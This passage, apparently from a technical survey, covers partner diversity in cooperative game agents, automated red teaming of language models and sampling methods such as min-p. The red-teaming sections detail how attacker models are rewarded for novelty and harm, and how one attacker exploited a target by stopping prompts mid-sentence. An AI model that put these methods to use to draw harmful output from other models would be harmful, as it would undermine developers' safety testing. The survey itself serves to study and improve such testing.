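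The difference between 3.68 and 2.48 is good evidence for mixed-play, since the two agents' partners were otherwise trained in the same way. Better variety may not be the only reason for the difference, because the CoMeDi agent was also better at cooking. In self-play it served 5.36 dishes, compared with 3.06 for the agent without mixed-play. Of the 25 people, 20 most often followed the convention that ordinary self-play had already produced. But nobody kept to a single convention throughout, so the other conventions were still useful to the final agent.

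CoMeDi trains one team at a time and keeps the earlier ones fixed. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) describes this as more stable than LIPO's training of all the teams at once. However, the designer must set two weights, and training uses a separate network to estimate the score for each cross-play pairing, so eight teams need 56 networks. Mixed-play also fails if players can signal without lowering their score. They could then repeat the handshake at every move and would recognise each other again right after the switch.

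### Sabotage without recognition

ADVERSITY and CoMeDi both work by making it harder to tell partners from strangers. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, argue that this is not enough, because some actions hurt strangers more than partners even when a player takes them with everyone. They illustrate this with games in which each player makes one choice and knows nothing about the other. In the game below, one player chooses a row, the other chooses a column, and both receive the number in the cell.

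| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The game has two good conventions, A with C and B with E. Each earns 1 in self-play, and mixing them earns 0. If the A–C team replaces C with D, its self-play score drops by only 0.1, but a stranger who plays B gets −1 instead of 0.

| Teams | Average self-play | Average cross-play | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–C and B–E | 1 | 0 | 1 |
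| A–D and B–E | 0.95 | −0.5 | 0.95 + 0.5λ |

The version with D scores higher once λ exceeds 0.1. Yet D is worse than C against both A and B, so a player who wanted a high score would never choose D.

Disguising the partner makes no difference, because the player chooses D in every case. Mixed-play doesn't help either, because a one-move game has no later point at which to switch. Lauffer and colleagues describe a similar game in which both teams end up with an action like D, scoring 0.9 in self-play and −1 in cross-play. They say that ADVERSITY and CoMeDi would both produce this result. They call it *self-sabotage*, meaning behaviour that goes against an agent's own interest in the underlying game.

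### Requiring a best response to somebody

Their remedy requires every policy to be a *best response* to at least one possible partner, meaning that no other policy would score higher with that partner. In the game above, C is the best response to A, and E is the best response to B. D is not the best response to any partner, even one who mixes A and B. If the partner plays A with probability *p*, C earns *p* on average and D earns 0.9*p* − (1 − *p*), which is always less.

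This is a feasibility constraint, like the minimal criterion in novelty search. A team that fails it can't compensate by being more incompatible, so D stays excluded however large λ is.

The constraint can also show that there is no variety to find:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

Rewarding incompatibility produces the teams A–C and B–D, which each score 0.9 in self-play and 0 in cross-play. But column E earns 1 whichever row its partner plays, so it is the only best response. Under the constraint, both teams play E and are fully compatible.

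In a game like Overcooked, nobody can check a policy against every possible partner, so *Rational Policy Gradient* enforces the rule indirectly. Each agent trains only to get a high score with a special partner, the *manipulator*. The manipulator receives the diversity reward, and it can influence the agent only through its own play, which changes what the agent learns. To train the manipulator, the method calculates how a small change in the manipulator's play would alter the agent's next learning step. The designer discards the manipulators after training. The agents also play a small share of their training games with one another, so that their later partners are not completely unfamiliar.

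Lauffer and colleagues compared three ways of training a pair of teams in a cramped Overcooked kitchen.

| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding incompatibility | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Rewarding incompatibility with Rational Policy Gradient | 240 | 240 |

The cross-play scores were low because agents sabotaged their partners by standing in front of the plate dispenser. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen contains very little genuine variety.

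Another of their results complicates that conclusion. They used Rational Policy Gradient to train a partner that would expose the weaknesses of an ordinary self-play agent, and the agent's score fell from 240 to 4.6 with this partner. The agent's routine relied on the cooks passing each other clockwise, but the new partner went anticlockwise. Both directions are sensible, so the kitchen does contain conventions that can clash. The cross-play score of 240 may partly reflect the agents' practice with one another.

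Despite CoMeDi's poor result, its final agent had been a better partner than the human expert when Sarkar and colleagues tested it with people in a kitchen of the same kind. So some sabotage among the practice partners may not stop the final agent from learning to cooperate.

The clearest evidence of sabotage comes from a game in which two players collect coins and earn a point if the coins' colours match. CoMeDi's cross-play score quickly fell to zero. When the researchers added a square that deducted 0.1 from both players' scores for each step either spent on it, CoMeDi's agents went there in cross-play, while agents trained with Rational Policy Gradient avoided it. In the original game, the Rational Policy Gradient agents first collected different colours, then picked up a matching coin and earned part of the reward.

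But variety alone did not make the agents robust. In a version of the coin game where players can't see each other, the researchers trained sensible partners to exploit each agent's weaknesses. The average score fell from 0.98 to 0.16 for a self-play agent and from 0.98 to 0.25 for one trained in a diverse pair. For an agent trained against such exploitative partners, it fell only from 0.93 to 0.84.

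Lauffer and colleagues report that rewarding incompatibility roughly doubles training time and that Rational Policy Gradient then triples it, making training about six times as long in all. The method also needs large batches of games because its estimates are noisy, and the researchers have not proved that it always ends with rational policies.

The constraint may also exclude useful partners. A slow cook is not a best response to any partner, since a faster cook would score higher with the same partner. But many people are slow cooks, and an agent meant to work with people needs practice with them.

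### Competence throughout the game

A condition on best responses leaves another gap. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) published *ROTATE* before Rational Policy Gradient appeared, but in a revised version they reply that a policy can be a best response from the start of the game and still sabotage situations that its ideal partner never reaches. The cook with the handshake is an example. With a partner who always picks up the dish, the sabotage never happens, so it doesn't lower the cook's reward. Rational Policy Gradient doesn't reward an agent for such behaviour, but its formal condition allows it.

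Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot cook that stops for the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. It does excellent work with a partner who keeps away, but once it has stopped, nobody can complete a dish with it.

ROTATE alternates between training the final agent and generating new partners that expose its weaknesses. A partner's main reward is the agent's *regret*, which is the partner's score with an ideal teammate minus its score with the agent. Regret alone can favour useless partners, as in a small game where the agent chooses the row and the partner chooses the column.

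| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 | 1 |
| **B** | 5 | 0 |

Suppose the agent always plays B. If the partner plays X, the agent earns 5, which is the most anyone could earn with that partner, so the regret is 0. If the partner plays Y, an ideal teammate would earn 1 and the agent earns 0, so the regret is 1. Maximising regret therefore selects Y, which is worse for everyone.

Adding a reward for competence corrects this. If *w* is the weight on the score with an ideal teammate, X earns 5*w* and Y earns 1 + *w*, so X earns more once *w* exceeds 0.25. Wang and colleagues proved that any partner that maximises this combined reward has a guaranteed minimum score with its ideal teammate, and that this minimum rises with *w*.

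Measuring competence only from the start of the game still leaves an incentive to sabotage. A partner can play well with its ideal teammate but become useless in situations that only the agent reaches, which increases the agent's regret without changing the competence score. ROTATE therefore measures both regret and competence in all the situations that come up during training. For instance, it lets the ideal teammate take over from a position that the agent has reached, so a partner that sabotages such positions loses competence reward.

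The researchers tested the difference in a five-round game. Two players earn 1 by both choosing H or both choosing T, while a third option, S, costs them 1 and ends the game. Partners trained on regret from the start of the game were almost certain to choose S in more than a third of the 341 positions where play can continue. With ROTATE, the probability of choosing S was close to zero in all 341 positions. Measuring competence only from the start helped less, and the average probability was 0.21 even at a weight of 5.

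This distinction mattered less in more complex games. Across five Overcooked kitchens and a food-gathering game, ROTATE got the best results with unfamiliar partners in five of the six tasks. When the researchers measured competence only from the start, performance came closer to ROTATE's in four of the six. They concede that this simpler condition was enough to reduce sabotage in these tasks.

CoMeDi was the strongest of the older methods. ROTATE beat it by 175.1 to 145.2 in the cramped kitchen, but only by 107.0 to 103.5 in one where the cooks have to pass each other ingredients. Both methods were also paired with models that imitate recorded human players, and scored relative to how well those models play with each other. On that measure, the two were within 0.04 of each other in four kitchens, and ROTATE led by 0.70 to 0.43 in the fifth. ROTATE has not been tested with real people, as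 CoMeDi was.

Wang and colleagues also looked for handshakes by replacing some of an ideal teammate's moves with random ones. In one kitchen, the average score fell only from 140.6 to 140.4 when 10% of moves were random. If the partners had required one exact opening move and sabotaged the game without it, the random moves would have spoiled the opening in nearly a tenth of games, and the score would have fallen much further. When half the moves were random, the score fell to 102.3. Videos of play in that kitchen showed no blocking or hoarding, but in the food-gathering game, 2 of 30 partners did nothing at all.

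ROTATE takes a lot of computation because it trains each new partner and its ideal teammate from scratch. The best competence weights also depend on the task. High weights worked best in the food-gathering game, but intermediate weights worked best in three of the kitchens, where very helpful partners left the agent with less to learn. The experiments didn't include Rational Policy Gradient, so there is no direct comparison between requiring a partner to play a best response to some other player and requiring it to be competent throughout the game.

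## Automated red teaming with novelty rewards, 2022 to 2026

ROTATE trains partners that expose a game-playing agent's weaknesses. Red teaming similarly exposes weaknesses in AI systems in general, by searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. Automated red teaming uses three models. An attacker writes a prompt, the target answers it, and a classifier called the *judge* scores how harmful the answer is.

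Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used one language model to find questions that drew offensive answers from another, a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters. They wanted varied, well-formed questions, so that the failures would resemble those real users might meet. They first asked a language model for half a million questions, of which 3.7% (18,444) drew an offensive answer. They then trained the questioning model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for drawing offensive answers. The most successful version drew them more than 40% of the time, but it kept returning to one theme that worked, and 78% of its questions contained the same word.

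Perez and colleagues had tried to prevent this by penalising the attacker for moving away from its starting model. The penalty used the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one model's probabilities are from another's. The 78% came from the weakest penalty they tried. With the strongest, the questions were about as varied and as effective as those written by paid human testers. The penalty preserves the starting model's variety but limits how good the attacker can become. Hong and colleagues later tried several penalty strengths and found none that gave both variety and a high success rate.

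### The curiosity objective, term by term

Hong and colleagues rewarded novelty directly, borrowing the idea from curious agents. Their objective has five terms:

total = harm − β × drift + λ_E × surprise + λ₁ × word novelty + λ₂ × meaning novelty

- *Harm* is the judge's probability that the target's answer is toxic.
- *Drift* is log π(x) − log π_ref(x). Here π(x) is the probability that the attacker gives to its prompt *x*, and π_ref(x) is the probability from a reference model, a copy of the attacker from before training. The average drift is the KL divergence.
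- *Surprise* is −log π(x), which is large when the attacker gave its own prompt a low probability. Rewarding it keeps the attacker's choices random, so researchers call this term an *entropy bonus*.
- *Word novelty* is minus the prompt's overlap with earlier prompts, counted in shared sequences of words.
- *Meaning novelty* is minus the similarity between the prompt's embedding and the embeddings of earlier prompts.

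Unnatural text can score well on the last three terms. A string of random letters shares no sequence of words with any earlier prompt, and its embedding is unlikely to be close to that of a sensible prompt. If the embedding model places all random strings close together, the attacker can combine real words from unrelated subjects instead. The surprise term also rewards random choices.

The drift term is meant to keep prompts close to natural language, but Hong and colleagues gave it a small weight, β = 0.001. They set the weight on surprise, λ_E, to 0.01 and both novelty weights to 1. Suppose the attacker writes ten tokens (words or pieces of words), giving each a probability of one in a thousand, while the reference model gives each one in a million. The surprise and the drift are then both 10 × ln 1,000, or about 69. After weighting, the prompt gains 0.69 for surprise and loses 0.07 for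 drift. For comparison, the harm score is at most 1.

A meaningless prompt is less likely to draw a harmful answer, but the other terms can make up for a low harm score.

Without a novelty reward, the entropy bonus made the prompts' embeddings only slightly more varied and did not reduce their word overlap. Raising λ_E to 1, which would make the surprise in the example worth 69, considerably reduced the share of toxic answers. The two novelty rewards and the entropy bonus worked best together.

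### The gibberish penalty

For target models that follow instructions, Hong and colleagues wanted prompts that a person might type, so they added another term to the reward, G(x) = −P(x), where P(x) is a public classifier's estimate of the probability that the prompt is gibberish. The classifier's documentation lists random characters, real words in a meaningless order, and milder cases with grammatical mistakes. This ad hoc penalty can subtract at most 1, so enough novelty could still outweigh it.

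Hong and colleagues report that the penalty was easy to satisfy and that every method reached G ≤ −0.1, "meaning that the majority of generated text is not gibberish". The inequality sign appears to be reversed. G is the negative of the gibberish probability, so G ≤ −0.1 means a probability of at least 10%, which would also be true of an attacker that wrote only gibberish. They presumably meant G ≥ −0.1, a probability of at most 10%. If so, and if that figure is an average over all prompts, their conclusion holds, because at most a fifth of the prompts could have a gibberish probability of 50% or higher.

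The penalty doesn't prevent incomplete sentences. One target, Dolly-v2-7B, tended to continue a prompt instead of following its instructions, and the attacker sometimes exploited this by stopping mid-sentence. At least four of the nine sample prompts in the paper break off this way. They reveal a real weakness, since a chatbot shouldn't finish an offensive sentence that someone else started. But four prompts on different subjects may all reveal the same weakness and still be rewarded as four discoveries.

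### What the novelty rewards achieved

Against two instruction-following targets, the attacker with novelty rewards drew more toxic answers than the other methods, and its prompts were more varied. When the target only had to continue a text, the attacker was about as successful as the other methods, and its prompts were again more varied. Some of this variety is to be expected, because Hong and colleagues measured it with word overlap and embeddings, the same quantities they had rewarded.

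The judge's mistakes make the number of faults harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to avoid toxic answers and that had given none on a standard set of prompts. The attacker found 196 prompts whose answers the judge scored as toxic, but the four examples in the main text look harmless. In one, the model responds as if the user were a language model and politely explains that a language model can't become a doctor. The judge gave this answer a 94% probability of being toxic. An attacker that tries more kinds of prompt has more chances to find such errors, so a novelty reward could increase false discoveries as well as real ones.

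### Other ways to get varied attacks

*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, addresses the problem that testers may not know in advance what a model's harmful behaviour looks like. The method collects a varied sample of the target model's outputs, uses it to define harm and train a judge, and then trains an attacker. Hong and colleagues tested the diversity reward from this work, which the attacker receives for drawing varied answers from the target.

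The answers varied, but eight of the nine sample prompts were almost the same question. A target that chooses its words partly at random can answer one question in many ways, so the attacker doesn't have to change its question. The target's randomness plays the same role that the noisy television played for curious agents.

Beutel and colleagues create some of the variety before training starts. A language model writes a long list of goals, each with its own yes-or-no test. One harmless example is to make the target urge the user to exercise daily. The main reward is another model's estimate of the probability that the target's answer passes the test for the current goal, so an attack that achieves only one goal earns little on the others.

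The attacker could still use the same tactic for every goal. Beutel and colleagues let it make several attempts in a row, include its earlier attempts in its input, and reward it for successful attacks that differ from them in style or tactics. Hong and colleagues' attacker does not receive its earlier attempts as input, so it can stop repeating an old prompt only when training changes its weights. Beutel and colleagues report that their attacks were highly effective and considerably more varied than those of earlier general methods.

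*DiveR-CT* (2024) turns the harm score into a constraint. The attacker only has to reach a threshold, not maximise the score, which leaves more room for novelty. Suppose a familiar attack has a harm score of 0.95 and a novelty score of 0.1, while an unusual one has 0.7 and 0.6. If the reward is harm plus novelty weighted by λ = 0.3, the familiar attack scores higher, at 0.98 to 0.88. If the only requirement is a harm score of at least 0.6, both attacks qualify and the unusual one ranks higher because it is more novel.

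Constraints in reinforcement learning usually apply to an average over outputs, so this one may not work like a quality gate, which checks each output. If three quarters of an attacker's prompts score 0.9 and the rest are gibberish that scores zero, the average is 0.675, which would still meet the requirement.

Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues avoid weights in *Rainbow Teaming* (2024). They use MAP-Elites, the evolutionary method that keeps the best candidate in each cell of a grid. Each cell combines a category of risk, such as fraud, with a style of attack. As the thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains, the program picks a stored prompt and a target cell, then alters a copy of the prompt to suit that cell. A judge compares the result with the prompt already there, and the more effective one stays. The method exploits the fact that an attack in one category often works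 in another after small changes.

The designer has to fix the categories in advance, though, and the size of the grid limits the number of prompts. A grid with ten categories and ten styles holds 100 prompts if each cell stores one, and it has no separate cell for a kind of fault the designer didn't think of. Small changes fill the grid quickly, but they may also leave many cells holding versions of the same attack.

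### How attackers narrow

Two studies from November 2026 tracked attackers trained without any reward for variety. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker and a defender against each other and measured the average distance between the embeddings of attacks with the same goal. After 24 updates, this distance had fallen to 63%, 61% and 63% of its value before training in three runs. The share of goals that the attacker achieved on its first attempt rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

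Some of the fall came from longer attacks, whose embeddings tend to be closer together. Among attacks of similar length, the runs retained between 68% and 72%. One family of tactics also grew from 14% of the successful attacks early in training to 63% at the end.

The follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for the cause. In each round, the attacker writes 16 attacks for every goal, and training compares each result with the group's average. If 4 of the 16 succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each failure gets about −0.6. These weights are the same whether the four successes use four different ideas or repeat one.

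In all 72 updates from the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were closer together than the full set of attacks. Attacks that resembled a previous success were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks. Training that favours success would therefore tend to favour a narrower group each time, although Tava did not test this directly by changing the reward.

In Tava's experiment, a defender that kept learning could learn to refuse the attacker's most common approach, but this only delayed the narrowing. After 12 updates, the attacker retained 89% of its spread against a learning defender and 50% against a fixed one. After 24, it retained 55% and 52%. An attacker with half the learning rate retained 71%, partly because it was also less successful. The size of the delay is uncertain because Tava ran each version once, and the runs with learning and fixed defenders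 already differed before the defender's first update.

Measuring word overlap did not reveal the narrowing. The average difference between attacks, measured by their three-word sequences, began at 0.95 out of 1 and stayed within 4% of that value throughout. Yet by the last few updates, at least 80% of the training attacks in the two versions with the normal learning rate began with the same four words. Two fifty-word attacks can share an opening and a tactic but have few three-word sequences in common. A reward for word novelty would probably have counted most of the training attacks as new.

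By the end of training, the narrow attackers in all three versions still achieved each of the 26 test goals in at least one of eight attempts. They could elicit harmful answers on many subjects, but they tested fewer methods of doing so. This matters little to a developer who wants a list of harmful subjects, but more to one who wants to find and block every method of eliciting harmful answers.

### Groups and cells are not faults

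One way to check for variety is to count the kinds of attack a search has found. Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, used MAP-Elites with a grid of 216 cells and filled 36 of them across four target models. But one of the four models never complied with an attack, and the cells filled for it held prompts whose answers the judge had scored as ambiguous at best. One of the grid's three features was prompt length, which is easy to increase by padding.

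Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, studied a search that sorts prompts into groups, or *species*, and uses the groups to choose parents. They measured similarity either with embeddings or with a model that estimates whether two prompts imply each other. They also compared two rules for forming groups. The first compares a new prompt with the best member of each group. The second links neighbours into chains, so two very different prompts can share a group if enough intermediate prompts connect them.

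Under the chain rule, 1.7% of the grouped prompts in a test collection were off-topic for their group when the measure was embeddings, compared with 81% when it was implication. The implication figure was higher because chains of loosely related prompts had merged into one large group.

Shelar and Desell then ran each combination ten times, with 2,000 prompts per run. The table gives the median score of the 50 best prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the median number of groups.

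| Measure and rule | Score of best 50 prompts | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, best member | 0.69 | 89 |
| Embeddings, chains | 0.80 | 55 |
| Implication, best member | 0.63 | 60.5 |
| Implication, chains | 0.80 | 2 |

The results varied too much between runs to show that the chain rule is better. But using more groups did not appear to improve the attacks, and it did not consistently make the best prompts more varied.

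Collections with equal scores could also differ greatly. At the highest scores, the embedding version with chains had 21 groups, which covered 20 of the topics in the starting prompts. The implication version with chains had 70 ungrouped prompts at that level, but they covered only seven topics, and 34 of them came from a single starting prompt. Those 34 variants probably reveal far fewer than 34 separate faults, though the 20 topics may not each reveal a separate fault either.

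### Varied failures as training material

A more direct test of a collection of failures is whether training on it makes a model more reliable. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, applied this test to models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They varied the object positions, lighting, colours and camera angle in a simulator to find scenes in which a robot fails.

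A search for scenes where a robot fails can score well by producing impossible ones, such as a scene where the camera can't see the table. Zhao and colleagues run the robot four times in each scene and use the share of failures as the score, except that a scene with four failures scores zero. A single success shows that the task is possible. Like other feasibility constraints, the rule excludes some useful candidates. If a robot succeeds in a hard scene 10% of the time, it will fail all four trials, and the scene will score zero, with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

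When the researchers drew scenes evenly from the whole permitted range, the scenes were varied, but the rule excluded most of them. Out of 800 scenes per robot model, an average of 0, 29 and 179 were usable failures for the three models.

The full method searches for usable failures that produce different internal responses in the robot model. It found more varied scenes than a search for failures alone. Zhao and colleagues then trained each robot model on its own successful attempts in the scenes from each search. They tested the models on the ordinary tasks and on three sets of difficult scenes kept out of training. The table shows average success over all four tests.

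| Robot model | Before training | Trained on scenes from failure search | Trained on scenes from varied search |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 52.2% | 45.5% | 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4% | 64.8% | 79.2% |
| π0.5 | 67.2% | 79.1% | 80.9% |

Training on the varied scenes gave the best result for every model, though the lead for π0.5 was under two percentage points. One of the difficult sets came from the varied search itself, which may have helped. All three models also got somewhat worse at the ordinary tasks. The results are still better evidence than a diversity score, because the training improved performance on scenes that other searches had found.

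### Generated test suites

Developers also need to know whether a change to a system has broken something. Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, had a language model write a varied set of tests for an airline's customer-service agent. The 90 tests covered 30 requirements, each with one routine request, one unusual request, and one difficult but legitimate request. Yadav then introduced seven defects, one at a time. A defect counted as detected if the pass rate fell by more than 10 percentage points and the fall was unlikely to be due to chance. The generated tests detected one of the seven defects, and a set of 50 hand-written tests detected none.

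Averaging causes much of the problem. If *b* of the *N* tests involve the broken part and passed before the change, failures in those tests can lower the overall pass rate by at most *b*/*N*. Twelve of the 90 tests involved the tool for cancelling bookings, and eight of those had passed. When Yadav removed the tool, all eight failed, but this lowered the overall pass rate by only 8.9 percentage points (8/90), which is below the threshold. On the twelve relevant tests alone, the pass rate fell by 67 percentage points.

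Removing the tool broke all three of the relevant hand-written tests that had passed. The total number of passes still rose from 25 to 27, because the outcomes of unrelated tests changed from run to run. Adding more varied tests wouldn't help unless some of them involved cancellations. It could even make the defect harder to see, since *N* would grow while *b* stayed the same.

Variety did help when the sets were the same size. A set of 30 routine requests detected none of the seven defects. Yadav also drew 20 mixed sets of 30 and checked each against all seven defects, detecting a defect in six of the 140 trials. Five of the six detections were of the same defect, an instruction to transfer every customer to a human. The unusual and difficult requests were more likely to trigger that behaviour, although the generated tests had no category for it. Yadav suggests also sorting tests by what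 the agent does in them, such as using a particular tool or transferring the customer, and reporting results separately for each category.

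## Sampling language models for variety, 2018 to 2026

The language models that wrote attacks and test requests in the previous section chose their words partly at random. Making that choice more random is the easiest way to get variety from a model because it needs no training, but it also makes poor words more likely.

### Temperature

A language model writes one token, often a whole word, at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the prompt and the text so far. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

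*Temperature*, T, changes the probabilities before the draw. If word *i* has probability pᵢ, its new probability is

pᵢ^(1/T) / [p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + … ]

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest words, and higher ones flatten the distribution.

Suppose one good word has a probability of 0.9, and 10,000 poor words share the rest equally, at 0.00001 each. At a temperature of 2, the formula takes the square root of each probability, so the good word has a weight of 0.949 and each poor word has a weight of 0.00316. The good word is still 300 times as likely as any single poor word, but the poor words together have a weight of 31.6, or 97% of the total.

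| Temperature | Chance of a poor word |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.08% |
| 1.0 | 10% |
| 1.2 | 43% |
| 1.5 | 83% |
| 2.0 | 97% |

One poor word can spoil the rest of an answer, because the model predicts every later word from text that includes the mistake. Longer answers are more likely to contain a poor word. If each word has a 1% chance of being poor, a 100-word answer has a 63% chance of containing at least one.

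Temperature is closely related to the weighted sum of quality and diversity. The flattened probabilities maximise the average log-probability under the original model plus T times the *entropy*, which measures how evenly the new probabilities are spread. T therefore acts as the diversity weight λ, and the entropy term rewards poor words as much as good ones.

### Truncation as a feasibility constraint

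*Truncation* removes unlikely words before the model's next word is sampled. *Top-k sampling*, which Angela Fan and colleagues used to generate stories in 2018, keeps the *k* most likely words. *Nucleus sampling*, or top-p, which Ari Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest group of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. *Min-p sampling*, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues presented in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), keeps every word whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely word's.

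Each rule is a feasibility constraint on single words, so a word that fails it cannot appear. The table applies the rules to the example after temperature has flattened the probabilities.

| Rule | Poor words kept at T = 1 | Chance of a poor word | Poor words kept at T = 2 | Chance of a poor word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 10,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 97% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 49 | 0.05% | 49 | 14% |
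| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0 | 0% | 8,970 | 97% |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

At a temperature of 2, the good word's probability is 0.029. Nucleus sampling has to reach a total of 0.9, so it includes almost 9,000 poor words. Min-p sets its threshold at a tenth of 0.029, or 0.0029, and removes every poor word because each has a probability of about 0.0001. Nucleus sampling would also remove every poor word here if the program truncated before applying the temperature.

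Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a model completing a sentence that says a rainbow results from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. The model gave "light" a probability of 98.3%, which fell to 34.4% at a temperature of 3. Nucleus sampling still allowed "water" and "moisture", while min-p left only "light" and "sunlight". In a story where the most likely continuation had a lower probability, the min-p threshold was also lower, so several continuations passed.

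These rules test a word's probability, which is only a proxy for its quality. They work well when the unlikely words are the bad ones.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues tested min-p on graduate-level science questions and school mathematics problems, using a model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Temperature | Science, nucleus | Science, min-p | Mathematics, nucleus | Mathematics, min-p |
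|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1.0 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 24.8 | 28.1 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2.0 | 6.5 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 6.2 |

Min-p clearly does less damage at high temperatures. The science scores are weak evidence of reasoning, however, because guessing among the four options would give 25%. The large gap at a temperature of 2 may mostly reflect whether the model could still produce a readable answer. In mathematics, min-p's accuracy at a temperature of 1.5 was about half its accuracy at 0.7.

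Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to rate sets of three stories from 1 to 10, and used the answers of the 54 who passed attention checks. They concluded that min-p was better than nucleus sampling in both quality and diversity.

*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined this evidence and rejected the conclusion. The original paper had left out a third of the human scores, those for sampling without truncation. It had also pooled all the settings in one statistical test, including a setting where nucleus sampling used *p* = 0.1. That setting nearly always keeps only the top word, so the three stories were almost bound to be alike, and their diversity scores were around 2 out of 10. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 separate comparisons using only the settings meant to give high diversity. Min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after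 they corrected for the number of tests.

They then ran the mathematics test on nine models with many temperatures and truncation settings, using about 6,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. When they compared the rules using the same number of settings for each, min-p's best score was largely indistinguishable from the others'. A rerun with a corrected prompt format favoured min-p for two models.

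Other evidence came from a language model that judged creative writing. The original paper reported the better of two win rates for min-p, 52.01%, but the worse of two for nucleus sampling, 50.07%. A later version reports the better rate for nucleus sampling, 50.43%. Nguyen and colleagues also withdrew a claim that more than 54,000 software repositories used min-p. That figure came from a search that returned many false matches.

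Min-p's developers responded to the criticism with a second human study, which used complete stories and different settings, and say that it reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p outperformed other methods only in conditions where its own quality and diversity scores were lower than at more ordinary settings. On this reading, min-p helps people who use a high temperature, but they would get better results by lowering it.

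The critique is convincing against the claim that min-p is generally superior. It doesn't rule out a smaller benefit, because the large mathematics experiment measured accuracy, not variety. Nguyen and colleagues had measured both, using 20 settings for each rule and counting variety only among correct answers, and min-p gave the better trade-off. Schaeffer and colleagues say that new evidence might change their conclusion.

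### Scores that reward incoherence

Measuring variety by wording overstates the benefit of high temperatures. A common score, *distinct-n*, divides the number of different *n*-word sequences in a set of outputs by the total number of such sequences. With *n* = 1, it is the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

| Two outputs | Different words out of 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|
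| "The dog chased the cat" and "The dog chased the ball" | 5 | 0.5 |
| "The dog chased the cat" and "A hound pursued some kitten" | 9 | 0.9 |
| "Purple seven whisper gravel the" and "Lunch orbit nine velvet of" | 10 | 1.0 |

The second pair scores well because the wording differs, even though the meaning is nearly the same, and the nonsense gets a perfect score. *Self-BLEU*, which measures how many word sequences the outputs share, has the same weakness.

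Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, compared several ways of generating text and recorded which gave the best trade-offs between variety and quality. A single instruction-following model, sampled at a range of temperatures, supplied 49.0% of the best trade-offs when they measured variety by wording, but 29.2% when they measured it by meaning. They attribute the higher figure to the long, low-quality text the model produced at high temperatures, which inflated the word-level scores.

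### Counting only useful differences

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, put a quality gate into the measure itself:

effective diversity = number of different meanings among valid outputs / total number of outputs

The test used open-ended programming tasks because a computer can check both validity and meaning. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something for every test input. Two programs have the same meaning if they return the same results. If 2 programs out of 10 are valid and do different things, the score is 0.2. If 9 are valid and show 5 different behaviours, the score is 0.5.

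Measuring effective diversity reversed the usual ranking of models. A *base model* has only learned to predict text. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, which usually narrows its output. Shypula and colleagues compared base models with models trained on human preferences. The base models' programs were more varied by 2.29 standard deviations when measured with embeddings, but the preference-trained models scored 1.29 standard deviations higher on effective diversity. Compared with models trained only on example answers, the preference-trained models had more duplicates among their valid programs, but produced enough additional valid programs to outweigh the duplicates.

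The main comparison used a pairwise version of the measure. As printed, the formula gives no credit for two failed programs but counts a working program and a failed one as different. Two identical working programs and two failed ones therefore score 4/6, or 0.67, while four identical working programs score zero. Some of the preference-trained models' lead could come from such mixed pairs. The formula for creative writing avoids this flaw by multiplying each pair's difference by both quality scores, and these models still led there by 1.53 standard deviations.

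For ordinary requests, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, treat two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot and new character names is not treated as different. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It agreed with the human labels on 79% of the remaining 100, so its counts of different answers are approximate.

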